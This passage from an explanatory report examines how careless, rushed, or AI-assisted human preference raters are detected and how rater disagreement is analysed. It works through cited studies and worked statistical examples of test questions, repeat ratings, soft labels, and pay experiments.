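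Suppose raters judge 90% of pairs carefully and use a shortcut on the other 10%. They finish 10% of the careful ratings in under a minute because the choice is obvious, and they finish 80% of the shortcut ratings that quickly. Of every 100 ratings, 9 are then fast and careful, and 8 are fast shortcuts. Rejecting every rating made in under a minute would discard more careful ratings than shortcuts. It would also remove some of the clearest pairs, so agreement among the remaining ratings might fall.

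When raters know the minimum time for a task, they learn to wait it out. If the minimum is one minute, a rater can pick the longer response in two seconds, do something else for 58 and then submit. The label is no better, and the time records become less useful for finding such raters because their times no longer stand out.

Comparing times on short and long pairs can help identify raters who don't read both responses. Someone who reads both should usually take longer over 3,000 words than over 480, while someone who waits for a timer takes about a minute either way. But under a five-minute cap, careful raters also take similar times on all the longest pairs. Time records can also be too low because some raters hide their hours, as the television writer did when he stopped his timer and carried on unpaid.

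Time records may also reveal fatigue that an average for the whole session hides. A rater who considers every pair in the first half of a session and 60% in the second has an average effort rate of 0.8, the same as a rater who considers 80% of pairs throughout. A rater who speeds up in the second half may be tired, but may also have become quicker with practice.

Test questions spread across the session can help tell these apart. In this example the rater would get 98% right in the first half and 79% in the second. A team would need roughly 35 test questions from each half to detect the drop reliably, but it could collect them over several sessions. It should also shuffle the pairs so that the harder ones don't all come at the end.

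### What raters read

A time record shows how long a pair was on the screen but not what the rater read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) collected more detail with an interface that blurred all the text except the words near the mouse pointer, so the pointer's movements showed roughly what people were reading. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, covers 300 Prolific raters and 1,000 preference pairs, with three raters per pair.

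Raters often stopped reading before the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly in the later parts. This may be sensible when a response starts badly, but it could also mean that raters miss a serious mistake in the last paragraph. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts.

In 54% of cases, raters went back to something they had already read, most often the response they later chose. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, but those who disagreed switched more often between the two responses, perhaps because they found the choice difficult.

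Raters who disagreed also spent more time per word than those who agreed, 338 milliseconds compared with 315, or about six seconds more over two responses of average length. This is the opposite of the pattern that would justify a minimum-time rule. The most likely explanation is that close calls take longer and produce more disagreement, so reading faster would not necessarily improve ratings.

The share of words that raters read did not differ significantly between cases where they agreed (58%) and cases where they disagreed (57%). Coverage below 100% is expected because raters naturally skip words such as "the". The researchers note that raters may read few words because they are careless or because the choice is obvious. They excluded the 1.9% of cases in which raters read less than a tenth of the words, and suggest treating abnormally fast reading as a possible sign of low quality. It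 seems reasonable to check such cases further.

These findings may not apply to ordinary projects. Uncovering text with a mouse is slower than normal reading, and some people in a pilot study complained about it. The researchers also left out the longest tenth of items, so PreferRead provides little evidence about how people handle two 1,500-word answers under a deadline. A company that used the interface would have to allow and pay for more time, or the slower reading could itself create the time pressure the company wanted to study.

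### Detecting AI-written ratings

Undisclosed AI use is hard to count because the people who know about it have a reason not to report it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who pay crowdworkers for written answers. Of the 100 with experience of such projects, 44 said they had seen AI-generated responses, as did 60% of those with more than five years' experience. The 44% figure could be too high if researchers with a particular interest in the problem were more likely to take part, or too low if some received AI answers without noticing.

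Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of it. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite research in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI on open-ended questions. All these figures concern written text, so they suggest that AI use could be common in raters' justifications, but they don't measure how often raters use it to choose preference labels.

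The 44 researchers mostly relied on two signs of AI use, an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 63.6%. Fewer noticed leftover formatting or close similarity between workers' answers (31.8% each). Only 11.4% used automatic detectors, which can fail when someone paraphrases the text. None of these signs proves AI use, since workers who make little effort can also finish quickly and good writers can produce fluent text themselves.

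Preference ratings are also hard to check because the label and the justification can have different origins. A rater might compare two answers carefully, write rough notes and ask a chatbot to correct the grammar. The retail specialist in The Verge's feature instead had a chatbot make machine-written text sound human. A text detector could flag the honest rater's justification and miss the specialist's. Even a justification in the rater's own words would not prove that the label reflects the rater's own judgement, since people sometimes defend choices they did not make.

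Researchers have tried to prevent AI use as well as detect it. Among those who expected the problem and took precautions, 67.7% warned workers against it, 61.3% added attention checks and 32.3% disabled copying and pasting. These measures make AI use harder but not impossible, and a warning may even give workers the idea. If AI help with grammar is acceptable, a project can instead ask raters to say when they used it, although few will admit it if they could lose their pay.

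### Comparing raters with an AI model

A label has no writing style to examine for signs of AI use. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this case in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They ask an AI model to label the same pairs, then check whether raters still agree with one another in ways the AI's labels don't explain.

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, the AI always prefers Response 1. Ana and Ben both choose Response 1 on 60 pairs and Response 2 on 20, and they split on the other 20, so they agree 80% of the time. Each chooses Response 1 on 70 pairs. If the team compared Ana's choice on one pair with Ben's choice on another, the two choices would match 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Their score is the difference, 22 percentage points. It is positive because they respond to something in the pairs that the AI's label doesn't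 capture.

If both raters copy the AI, they choose Response 1 on all 100 pairs. They then agree 100% of the time whether their choices are compared on the same pair or on different pairs, so their score is zero. Two coin flippers also score about zero, because they agree about half the time in both comparisons. The score is the numerator of Cohen's kappa, P_o − P_e, calculated separately for the pairs where the AI preferred each response. The team could also detect the length shortcut this way by grouping pairs by which response was longer.

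Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI responses. They replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. A randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time with the new method, compared with 65% for plain agreement. In the least favourable tenth of the mixtures they tried, the figures were 77% or lower for the new method and 40% or lower, worse than chance, for plain agreement.

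An 85% success rate is useful for deciding whose work to check next, but it doesn't justify dismissing people, because in 15% of comparisons the cheat would score at least as well as the real rater. The researchers also had no way of knowing whether some of the supposedly honest raters had used AI.

The simulated copiers were also easier to detect than real raters might be, because they used AI on every item and the researchers knew which model. When the copier and the team used different models, the AI labels often still shared something that the team's model didn't account for. A real rater might use several chatbots, or use one only for the long pairs.

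The method also works only if people's choices differ from the AI's. If Ana and Ben had honestly chosen Response 1 on all 100 pairs, they would have scored zero too. This makes the method a poor fit for the clear pairs that make good test questions, and it will become less useful if AI models get better at predicting what people prefer. A team can use test questions for the clear pairs and this method for more contested ones.

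### Which check catches which fault

The table applies to raters who don't know which pairs are test questions or repeats. None of the checks can identify a rater who reads carefully and then marks what the reviewer seems to want, because that rater and an honest one usually give the same answer on clear pairs.

| Fault | Test questions | Repeated pairs | Time and reading records | Comparison with AI labels |
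|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Yes, with a few dozen | Yes, if careful raters are consistent | Only if the rater is also unusually fast | Yes |
| Always the longer response | Yes, if the shorter one is often right | No | Until the rater learns to wait | Only if the team also groups pairs by length |
| Always the first response | Yes, if the right answer varies in position | Yes, if the team swaps the order | Until the rater learns to wait | Yes |
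| Pasted AI verdicts | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, as a reason to look further | Yes, if the AI models are similar |
| Fatigue | Yes, if spread across the session | Yes, if the team compares early and late pairs | Sometimes, but practice looks similar | Not reliably |
| Lack of knowledge | Yes, if specialists wrote the answers | No | No | No |
| Guessing the reviewer's view | No | No | No | No |

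## Finding out why raters disagree

Raters who pass every test question can still disagree, and how a team should respond depends on why. If one rater skimmed, the team should discard that rater's label. If the instructions don't specify whether accuracy matters more than tone, the team should rewrite the instructions, because discarding labels would only hide the problem.

### Seven sources of disagreement

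The table gives an example of each source of disagreement, the pattern it tends to leave and a sensible response. The database and pet examples come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of why raters disagree.

| Source | Example pair | Pattern in the data | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | One lisinopril answer gives a dangerous dose, and the rater clicks the wrong end of the scale | Rare, scattered errors; the written reason contradicts the label | Let raters correct labels; use several raters |
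| Low effort | Two 1,500-word answers on tenancy law, neither of them read | Failed test questions; more reversals on long pairs | Fix the time limit or pay; discard the labels |
| Unclear instructions | A correct but rude answer and a polite one with a small mistake | Raters ask questions and change their own answers until a new rule arrives | Add the rule and rate again |
| Different readings of "helpful" | The long lisinopril explanation and the short advice | Raters repeat their own choices; splits follow one feature across many pairs | Define the word, or ask about each quality separately |
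| Underspecified prompt | A user tells the model to pretend to be a database server; one response introduces itself, the other shows a command prompt | Disputes cluster on certain prompts and fade when the prompt gives more detail | Accept both, or reward a question back to the user |
| Different values | A user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet; one response rejects the idea, the other lists some | Stable choices that survive clearer instructions | Record the split and choose a policy openly |
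| No real preference | Two nearly identical replies to "Hello" | Most raters reverse themselves; many choose a tie if they can | Offer a tie option; leave the pair out |

Unclear instructions and different readings both come from wording, but unclear instructions can also make a rater disagree with herself. A rater who doesn't know whether rudeness matters may decide one way on Monday and the other on Thursday. A rater who is sure that "helpful" means "informative" will choose consistently, and she won't ask about the word because she doesn't realize it could be read another way.

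Different readings of the question are harder to tell apart from different values, since both split raters consistently. The team can test for this by rewording the question, for example by replacing "Which response is more helpful?" with "Which response gives him something useful to do today?" If the raters now agree, they had disagreed about what "helpful" meant. Some may still choose the long explanation because they think patients deserve the full picture, and rewording won't remove that difference.

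Raters' backgrounds are only a weak guide to their values. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher scores, and more educated people gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the model allowed traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. A team will learn more about whether a rater holds a stable view by asking them the same question again than by looking up their age or politics.

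### How much disagreement is taste

Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs where raters chose different responses, excluding those where no rater had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per pair, and 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, which has three to five.

For each dataset, three of the researchers then read 50 pairs that raters had disagreed on and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Format was a likely cause in 20% and 32% respectively, and an underspecified prompt in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the responses, which some raters may have missed or forgiven, were a likely cause in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not rater error.

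I would rely less on the 39% in drawing that conclusion, because one dissenting rater is enough for a pair to count as split.

Suppose all four raters would choose the same response if they were careful, and each has an effort rate of 0.8. Each then has a 10% chance of picking the other response. Ignoring ties, at least two raters will disagree on 34% of pairs, even though their tastes don't differ.

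Reading the disputed pairs afterwards doesn't establish why raters disagreed, because most pairs of responses differ in length and a reader can usually find some difference to explain a dispute. Applying the same coding to pairs on which raters agreed would help. If length stood out just as often in those pairs, it would explain little of the disagreement. The 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs on which raters strongly favoured opposite responses are better evidence that raters' tastes differ, although someone clicking at random can also give a strong verdict.

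A reward model's scores can hide disagreement between raters, whatever its causes. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 scores after combining the ratings for each pair of responses into a single label. Its predicted scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters had agreed on a winner, and still by 1.34 points when they had strongly favoured opposite responses.

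### Ratings without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether some ratings express a preference at all. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Their position paper sorts ratings into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to click something. Teams should exclude it or give it less weight.
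- A constructed preference is a judgement that the rater builds on the spot from whatever stands out, and might build differently next time. Teams should improve the question and interpret the answer with caution.
- A measurement artefact comes from a confusing task or a misread item. Teams should fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes, even if these are still unsettled. Teams should train on it and preserve differences between people.

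A team can tell the types apart by repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the responses, or comparing a rater's answers on related items. Answers that look random when an item is repeated suggest a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. When raters consistently read "helpful" in different ways, the researchers recommend comparing how groups of raters respond to the same items and interviewing some of the raters.

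The cheapest version of the repeat test shows each rater 5% to 8% of their items twice, at least 20 items apart, for a total of 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If a rater gives the same answer on 80% of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 18 points. That is precise enough to identify raters who answer at random, but not those who skim a fifth of their work.

### The repeat test on PRISM

PRISM is a dataset in which 1,500 people talked to chatbots and rated the replies. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

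They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one constructed preference, the same person scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases were artefacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that just repeated the prompt, and one was a genuine but unsettled preference.

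These proportions can't show how common missing preferences are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases partly by content. If nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, an inconsistent score for one is almost by definition a non-attitude, and all 18 cases with generic content were classified that way.

The way PRISM collected its ratings leaves other explanations open. People rated replies on a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the number, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), so small differences in score may mean little. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that after the opening turn, they rated two replies sampled from the same model. If the two were identical, some "repeats" may have been rated side by side rather than at different times. The matching also didn't require the earlier conversation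 to be the same, so a reply such as "You're welcome!" may have deserved a lower score when it followed bad advice.

The paper's broader finding is that a typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of pairs with similar prompts. This figure is harder to interpret because PRISM asked people to rate up to four replies to one prompt, and someone who gives a good reply 80 and a poor one 40 isn't being inconsistent. In a smaller set, the researchers found 135 differences between ratings with identical prompts, but only 65 of these also involved identical replies.

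### Rewording and difficult prompts

For the rewording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful a prompt is. They picked three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points.

Such large gaps were more common for some of the three pairs than for others. They occurred only 5% of the time for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but 22.2% of the time for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, even though the average scores for the software questions were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. Some raters scored the first software question higher and others the second, as they would if the question were difficult and they had no settled answer.

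Two requests to run a nuclear reactor dangerously produced large gaps 24.2% of the time, but in this case the average rating also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7. One request was to rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other was to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Some raters may have pictured a saboteur in one case and a reckless operator in the other. If so, they were responding to a difference in meaning that the researchers had judged unimportant.

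### What dropping inconsistent raters changed

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. Its appendix supports smaller effects. The 13.19 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, and dropping one half moves the overall mean by only half that gap, about 6.6 points.

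For the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the result on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published figure may come from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but no team would apply both filters.

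The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem, because it doesn't involve repeating anything. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as child safety, with how much they vary across random prompts:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance across random prompts

Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to include prompts that vary in how harmful they are. A language model wrote 11 versions of each starting prompt, from benign to unambiguously harmful, and the final selection favoured borderline cases. A careful rater should therefore give different scores to prompts on the same theme.

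Suppose two raters score five prompts about child safety and five about weapons, and each set ranges from harmless to dangerous. One rater reacts to the topic and gives every child-safety prompt 90 and every weapons prompt 70. Her scores don't vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0, and her mean is 80. The other rater judges how harmful each prompt is and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in both themes. His mean is 50 and his ratio is about 1.1, which by the paper's standard is no more structured than random grouping. Dropping him would raise the average harm score and remove the rater who made finer distinctions.

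That pattern matches the paper's finding that raters with higher ratios gave lower harm scores (a correlation of −0.65). But someone who moved the slider at random would also have a ratio near 1 and a mean score near 50, so carelessness could also explain the correlation.

The researchers' statistical model suggests that the inconsistency comes more from the items than from the raters. After accounting for raters' traits, about half of the remaining variation in the ratio lay between themes (0.036 of 0.070) and only 11% between people. If a particular group of raters had no opinions, more of the variation should lie between people. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that the problem isn't just a few bad raters, and that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. Their experiments show that people can contradict themselves by wide margins, but not how often this is because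 they have no preference and how often it is because the item is hard.

### Judging the same pairs twice

Teams can learn more by having several raters judge the same pairs twice. Suppose six raters judge 100 pairs, then judge them again a week later in a new order, with the two responses in each pair swapped. At 60 cents each, the 1,200 ratings cost $720.

Let W be how often a rater makes the same choice both times, and B how often two different raters make the same choice. On a given pair, rater i prefers a particular response with probability p_i and rater k prefers it with probability p_k. If every judgement is independent and these probabilities stay the same from one week to the next, then

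W − B = average of (p_i − p_k)²

The gap is zero if everyone has the same leanings and grows as their stable leanings diverge. It also splits the disagreement rate into two parts:

1 − B = (1 − W) + (W − B)

Here 1 − W measures how inconsistent raters are with themselves, and W − B measures how much they consistently differ from each other. An ordinary agreement check would give 70% for each of the following three projects.

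| Project | Same rater twice (W) | Two raters (B) | Inconsistency within raters | Stable differences between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm views | 95% | 70% | 5 points | 25 points |
| Mixed | 82% | 70% | 18 points | 12 points |
| Unstable answers | 70% | 70% | 30 points | 0 points |

The team with firm views should look at how its raters read the instructions and what they value, while the team with unstable answers should look at effort, unclear rules and the difficulty of the pairs. Replacing the second team's raters with people of more similar backgrounds would not help, because the current raters' leanings already match.

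Dsouza and Kovatchev used a similar design. Their raters judged each pair in two formats at different times, once by choosing a response and once by scoring each response from 1 to 5. The preference implied by a rater's scores matched that rater's direct choice only 60% of the time. Two different raters agreed with each other about as often, 59% of the time when choosing and 54% when scoring.

The same two people judged each pair in both formats, so stable differences in taste should have produced the same disputes in both. Only about a quarter of the sharpest disputes in one format reappeared in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items. But no one judged a pair twice in the same format, so some of the change could come from raters' ordinary inconsistency.

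### What the design leaves mixed together

A low W can come from careless raters or hard pairs, and looking at which pairs have reversals helps tell these causes apart. Suppose two projects each have six raters, 100 pairs and a W of 80%. In the first, each rater guesses on their own random 40 pairs. In the second, all six raters are sure about the same 60 pairs and torn on the other 40. About 26 pairs would have no reversals in the first project, compared with about 61 in the second. At least four of the six raters would reverse on about 2 pairs in the first project and 14 in the second.

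Even when reversals cluster on the same pairs, you can't tell from the counts why raters are torn. Two good poems about a goldfish and two identical greetings could both produce repeat rates near 50%, although people may care about the poems. Asking raters how sure they are, or letting them choose "no preference", can distinguish these cases. The difference may not matter much for training, because the model can't learn from either pair which response people prefer.

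Stable differences between raters are also ambiguous, because a rater who takes shortcuts or has their own interpretation of "helpful" can be as consistent as one with firm views. To tell these causes apart, the team still has to group the choices by response length, reword the question or talk to the raters.

The split is also less accurate when raters remember their earlier answers. If raters in the unstable project copy a fifth of their earlier choices, six points of inconsistency look like differences in taste. With only six people and 100 pairs, a gap of two or three points between W and B could easily be due to chance.

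### When the timing points to incentives

If raters disagree more about comparable pairs on the afternoon before a deadline, rushing is a more likely explanation than a change in their values.

Suppose careful raters agree on 74% of pairs early in a project but on only 66% during the last day before delivery. Under the effort-rate model, their effort has fallen from 1 to about 0.82. If they also repeat their own choices less often that day, that would support this explanation. If they repeat them as often as before, the team should first check whether the final batch contained more contentious prompts. Raters who can choose their tasks may also leave the difficult ones until last.

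The same comparison works for the last hours of a shift or the weeks after a pay cut. For a pay cut, the team should compare the same people before and after, because experienced raters may have left, and new ones could lower agreement even if everyone who stayed was as careful as ever.

Disagreement that suddenly disappears is also suspicious. Suppose a project starts requiring raters to reach consensus, and recorded agreement jumps from 70% to 98% within a week. When raters privately repeat items, each still makes the same choice only 82% of the time. Since W − B can't be negative, independent raters with stable leanings can't agree with one another more often than they agree with themselves, apart from chance variation. Agreement of 98% therefore means they are no longer judging independently. They might be conferring, copying or guessing what the reviewer wants.

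### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice can also create disagreement where raters would accept both responses. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either year can be a reasonable answer, but picking one removes the other from the training target.

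In one study, 20 Malaysians judged AI responses to 107 prompts on locally relevant and often value-laden topics. Each prompt had three responses and was shown to three people, who could each accept all, some or none of them. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two people. A system that keeps only the most accepted response to each of these prompts would discard at least one other that most of the raters accepted.

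The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted responses. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. Three raters per prompt are also too few to show widespread agreement on several answers.

Picking one winner per prompt also made response A look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 for B and 14 for C, even though most raters accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. With three raters, ties are common. If raters accepted all three responses at random and at the same rate, and ties went to the response listed first, A would get about 56 wins, B 31 and C 19. Much of A's lead could therefore come from the tie-breaking rule.

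The study better supports the narrower claim that people asked for one winner would have had to suppress a second answer they often found acceptable. The written reasons Chua and colleagues collected show that some of the discarded answers made sense from a local or practical point of view. Asking "Is each response acceptable?" before "Which is better?" would preserve that information.

### Filtering, averaging or keeping disagreement

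When a pair has a right answer, averaging works well to correct slips and independent guesses. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. Averaging works badly when raters disagree because their values differ. If 60% of people would reject the pet-discipline request and 40% would answer it, a large enough panel will nearly always vote to reject, and the resulting label will look the same as a unanimous one.

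Filtering makes sense when the team has separate evidence that a label carries no information, such as a rater's failed test questions. Ghafouri and colleagues favour excluding non-attitudes, but say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by their measures improves reward models. Filtering can also change policy unintentionally. In PluriHarms, keeping only the raters with low ratios would make the harm labels stricter, whether or not those raters were more careful.

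Disagreement is worth keeping because a developer may need to know that a question divides people. A soft label records the share of raters who chose each response, such as 60% and 40%, instead of naming a winner. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response. These models recognised divisive pairs better, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

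Choices between pairs can't fully determine such a range, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove for a common type of model. It gives each response an average reward r and a spread s, which measures how much opinions of it vary:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the average reward gap divided by the combined spread into a probability. Doubling every reward and every spread leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if 69% of people prefer A, the average gap could be 0.5 with a combined spread of 1, or 1 with a combined spread of 2.

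Their solution adds two rough judgements of each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1, a response that 84% of people find acceptable and 50% find good has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If only 69% find it acceptable and 50% still find it good, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2, so opinion is more divided. Fang and colleagues report better reward models with this method, but the extra labels came from AI models, not people.

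Preserving information about disagreement may not require many raters for each pair. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges to predict how opinion would divide. With the same total number of labels, judges trained on 50,000 prompts with one label each predicted more accurately than judges trained on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. However, the two versions used different training methods, and the result may not carry over to human raters because the labels came from Google's Gemini playing various personas.

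The strongest objection to soft labels is that they can make carelessness look like a minority view. Suppose every careful rater would reject an answer with a wrong drug dose, but raters read only 40% of pairs carefully and guess at random on the rest. About 30% of the labels would favour the answer with the wrong dose, and a reward model trained on them would predict that three people in ten prefer it.

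Soft labels also leave developers to decide what a chatbot should say. If 60% of people want it to refuse and 40% want an answer, the developers have to choose a policy, ask the user for more context or let users set their own preference.

The most defensible approach is to discard labels from raters who demonstrably guessed, take the majority where a correct answer exists, and keep the split where raters repeat their choices after the instructions have been clarified. Teams often won't know the cause of a disagreement when the labels arrive, so they should store each rater's original choice and reason. If they keep only the winning response, they can't re-analyse the labels when they later discover that raters disagreed about what "helpful" meant.

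## Testing whether pay and deadlines cause the errors

If a rater gets 85% of test questions right, the team can't tell from the score whether the errors came from rushing, not knowing the subject or misreading the instructions. Teams often look for raters who do worse than their colleagues, which can identify one careless person but not a problem that affects everyone. If a five-minute cap makes all 100 raters skim the long pairs, their scores fall together and nobody stands out. Replacing all the raters would produce the same scores, because the new ones would work under the same cap.

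To learn whether a rule causes errors, the team has to change it for some raters and leave it alone for others.

### A randomised trial

A team that suspects its time cap causes errors could keep the cap at five minutes for half of its raters and raise it to fifteen for the rest, at the same hourly pay. Random assignment should make skill and experience about equal in both groups. Everyone then rates the same mix of pairs, with the same test questions hidden among them.

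The number of answers needed from each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [A(1 − A) + B(1 − B)] / (A − B)²

A and B are the two accuracy rates. The constants limit false alarms to 5% and give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 90% accuracy from 85% takes about 680 answers per group.

That figure is right only if every answer is independent, but answers from one person tend to be right or wrong together. With 20 answers per rater and a within-rater correlation of 0.1, the team has to multiply it by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which gives about 1,970 answers per group, or roughly 100 raters. Asking each rater more questions helps only a little. With 40 answers each, the trial needs about 84 raters per group, and no number of questions would bring that below 68.

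Few projects have 200 raters to spare, but a team can shrink the trial in two ways. If the cap affects only long pairs, the team can test only those, and needs about 30 raters per group to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. Alternatively, each rater can work under both limits, in random order, so that the team compares each person's answers under one limit with their answers under the other. About 30 raters in total, each giving 20 answers under each limit, could then detect the five-point difference. This assumes that the cap affects everyone equally and that habits from the first period don't carry over into the second. The second assumption is doubtful if people have learned to skim.

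The test questions can also show what kind of error the cap causes. Suppose raters are 90% accurate without the cap. If the cap makes them guess at random more often, their accuracy might fall to 85% whether the longer or the shorter response is better. If it instead makes them pick the longer response regardless of quality on an eighth of the pairs, overall accuracy is again 85%, but they get about 91% right where the longer response is better and 79% where the shorter one is. Expert audits can extend the comparison to pairs without an agreed answer, provided the expert doesn't know which group a rater belongs to.

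Random assignment can show when raters guess what the reviewer wants, which none of the automated checks could do. The team tells one group that the reviewer's approval affects their pay and tells the other that it doesn't. If the reviewer likes long answers, and raters choose the longer response on 60% of contested pairs in the first group and 50% in the second, the reviewer's taste is influencing the labels. The team needs about 56 raters per group, again with 20 answers each, to detect that gap.

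Higher pay attracts different people, which can bias a trial of pay. In one experiment in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues avoided this by first paying workers five cents to agree to hear about future tasks. They then randomly divided those who agreed into groups and showed each group only its own offer. It also helps to check whether more people quit one group than the other. If slow, careful raters leave the group with a time limit, the trial ends up comparing different kinds of people.

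A trial that finds no difference can still miss a small effect of the pay or deadline rule. With 100 raters per group and accuracy near 90%, the margin of error on the difference is about three percentage points.

### Before-and-after comparisons, interviews and exits

When a trial is impossible, the team can compare scores before and after a rule change, ideally alongside a second project that kept the old rule. If accuracy fell from 90% to 85% where the time limit changed and from 90% to 88% where it didn't, the new limit probably accounts for about three of the five percentage points lost.

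Managers tend to introduce a bonus after a bad week, and an unusually bad week is likely to be followed by a better one anyway, so ratings may improve even if the bonus has no effect. A company that plans to change a rule for everyone can avoid this problem by introducing the change team by team in random order and comparing the teams that have it with those still waiting.

Confidential interviews can reveal practices that no measure records, such as stopping the timer and continuing to work unpaid. The interviewer should come from outside the vendor and should not pass on names. If a fifth of raters do this, ten randomly chosen interviews have an 89% chance of including at least one of them, though that person still has to feel safe enough to mention it. Interviews help identify what to test, but they can't measure how much a rule reduces accuracy.

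Records of who left a project can show whether accuracy fell because raters became less careful or because better raters quit. If half of a project's 100 raters score 95% and the other half score 85%, the average is 90%. If a pay cut then drives out 30 of the better raters, the average falls to about 88%, even though nobody has become less careful. The pay cut still caused the fall, but coaching the remaining raters wouldn't address it.

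### What pay experiments found

Researchers were running randomised pay experiments long before chatbots, mostly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. Mason and Watts reported in 2009, from two such experiments, that higher pay made people do more work but not better work. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. Paying by quota, however, produced better work for less money than an equivalent rate per piece. *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, a later large experiment, also reports that performance pay strongly increased the quantity of work. On a rating project, that increase could come from raters skimming more.

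Ho and colleagues found that pay can improve quality too. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article containing 20 spelling mistakes the researchers had inserted. Everyone was offered 50 cents. One group could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, a second group got the extra dollar regardless, and a third got no bonus. Workers in each bonus group found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than those in the third group, a barely statistically significant difference. The conditional bonus cost less, with total pay averaging 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

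The same experiment suggests that fear of rejection raises effort. When the researchers guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found at least one mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. But the same fear could make preference labels worse. Proofreaders can please a client only by finding mistakes, whereas preference raters can also please a reviewer by choosing whatever the reviewer seems to like.

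Later experiments by Ho and colleagues found limits to what bonuses can do. A five-cent bonus made little or no difference to proofreading, but across bonuses from nothing to a dollar, proofreaders found 1.4 more mistakes per extra dollar. When 220 people transcribed handwriting, a bonus had no significant effect, perhaps because accuracy was already 95%. A bonus also had no significant effect when 400 people transcribed heavily accented speech, although accuracy without one was only 75%. Those workers seem to have been unable to make out any more of the speech.

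The researchers argue that bonuses help when extra effort produces better work. In the proofreading task, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, while in the transcription tasks time and quality were not significantly related. They suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay to check whether spending more time improves quality before offering a bonus. By that reasoning, a bonus could improve judgements of two long answers about tenancy law, where the work is mostly reading. It would help less if a rater can't tell a safe dose from a dangerous one and can't look it up. A rating pilot should compare different people on the same pairs of answers, because closely matched pairs take longer to judge and would otherwise make slow work look worse than it is.

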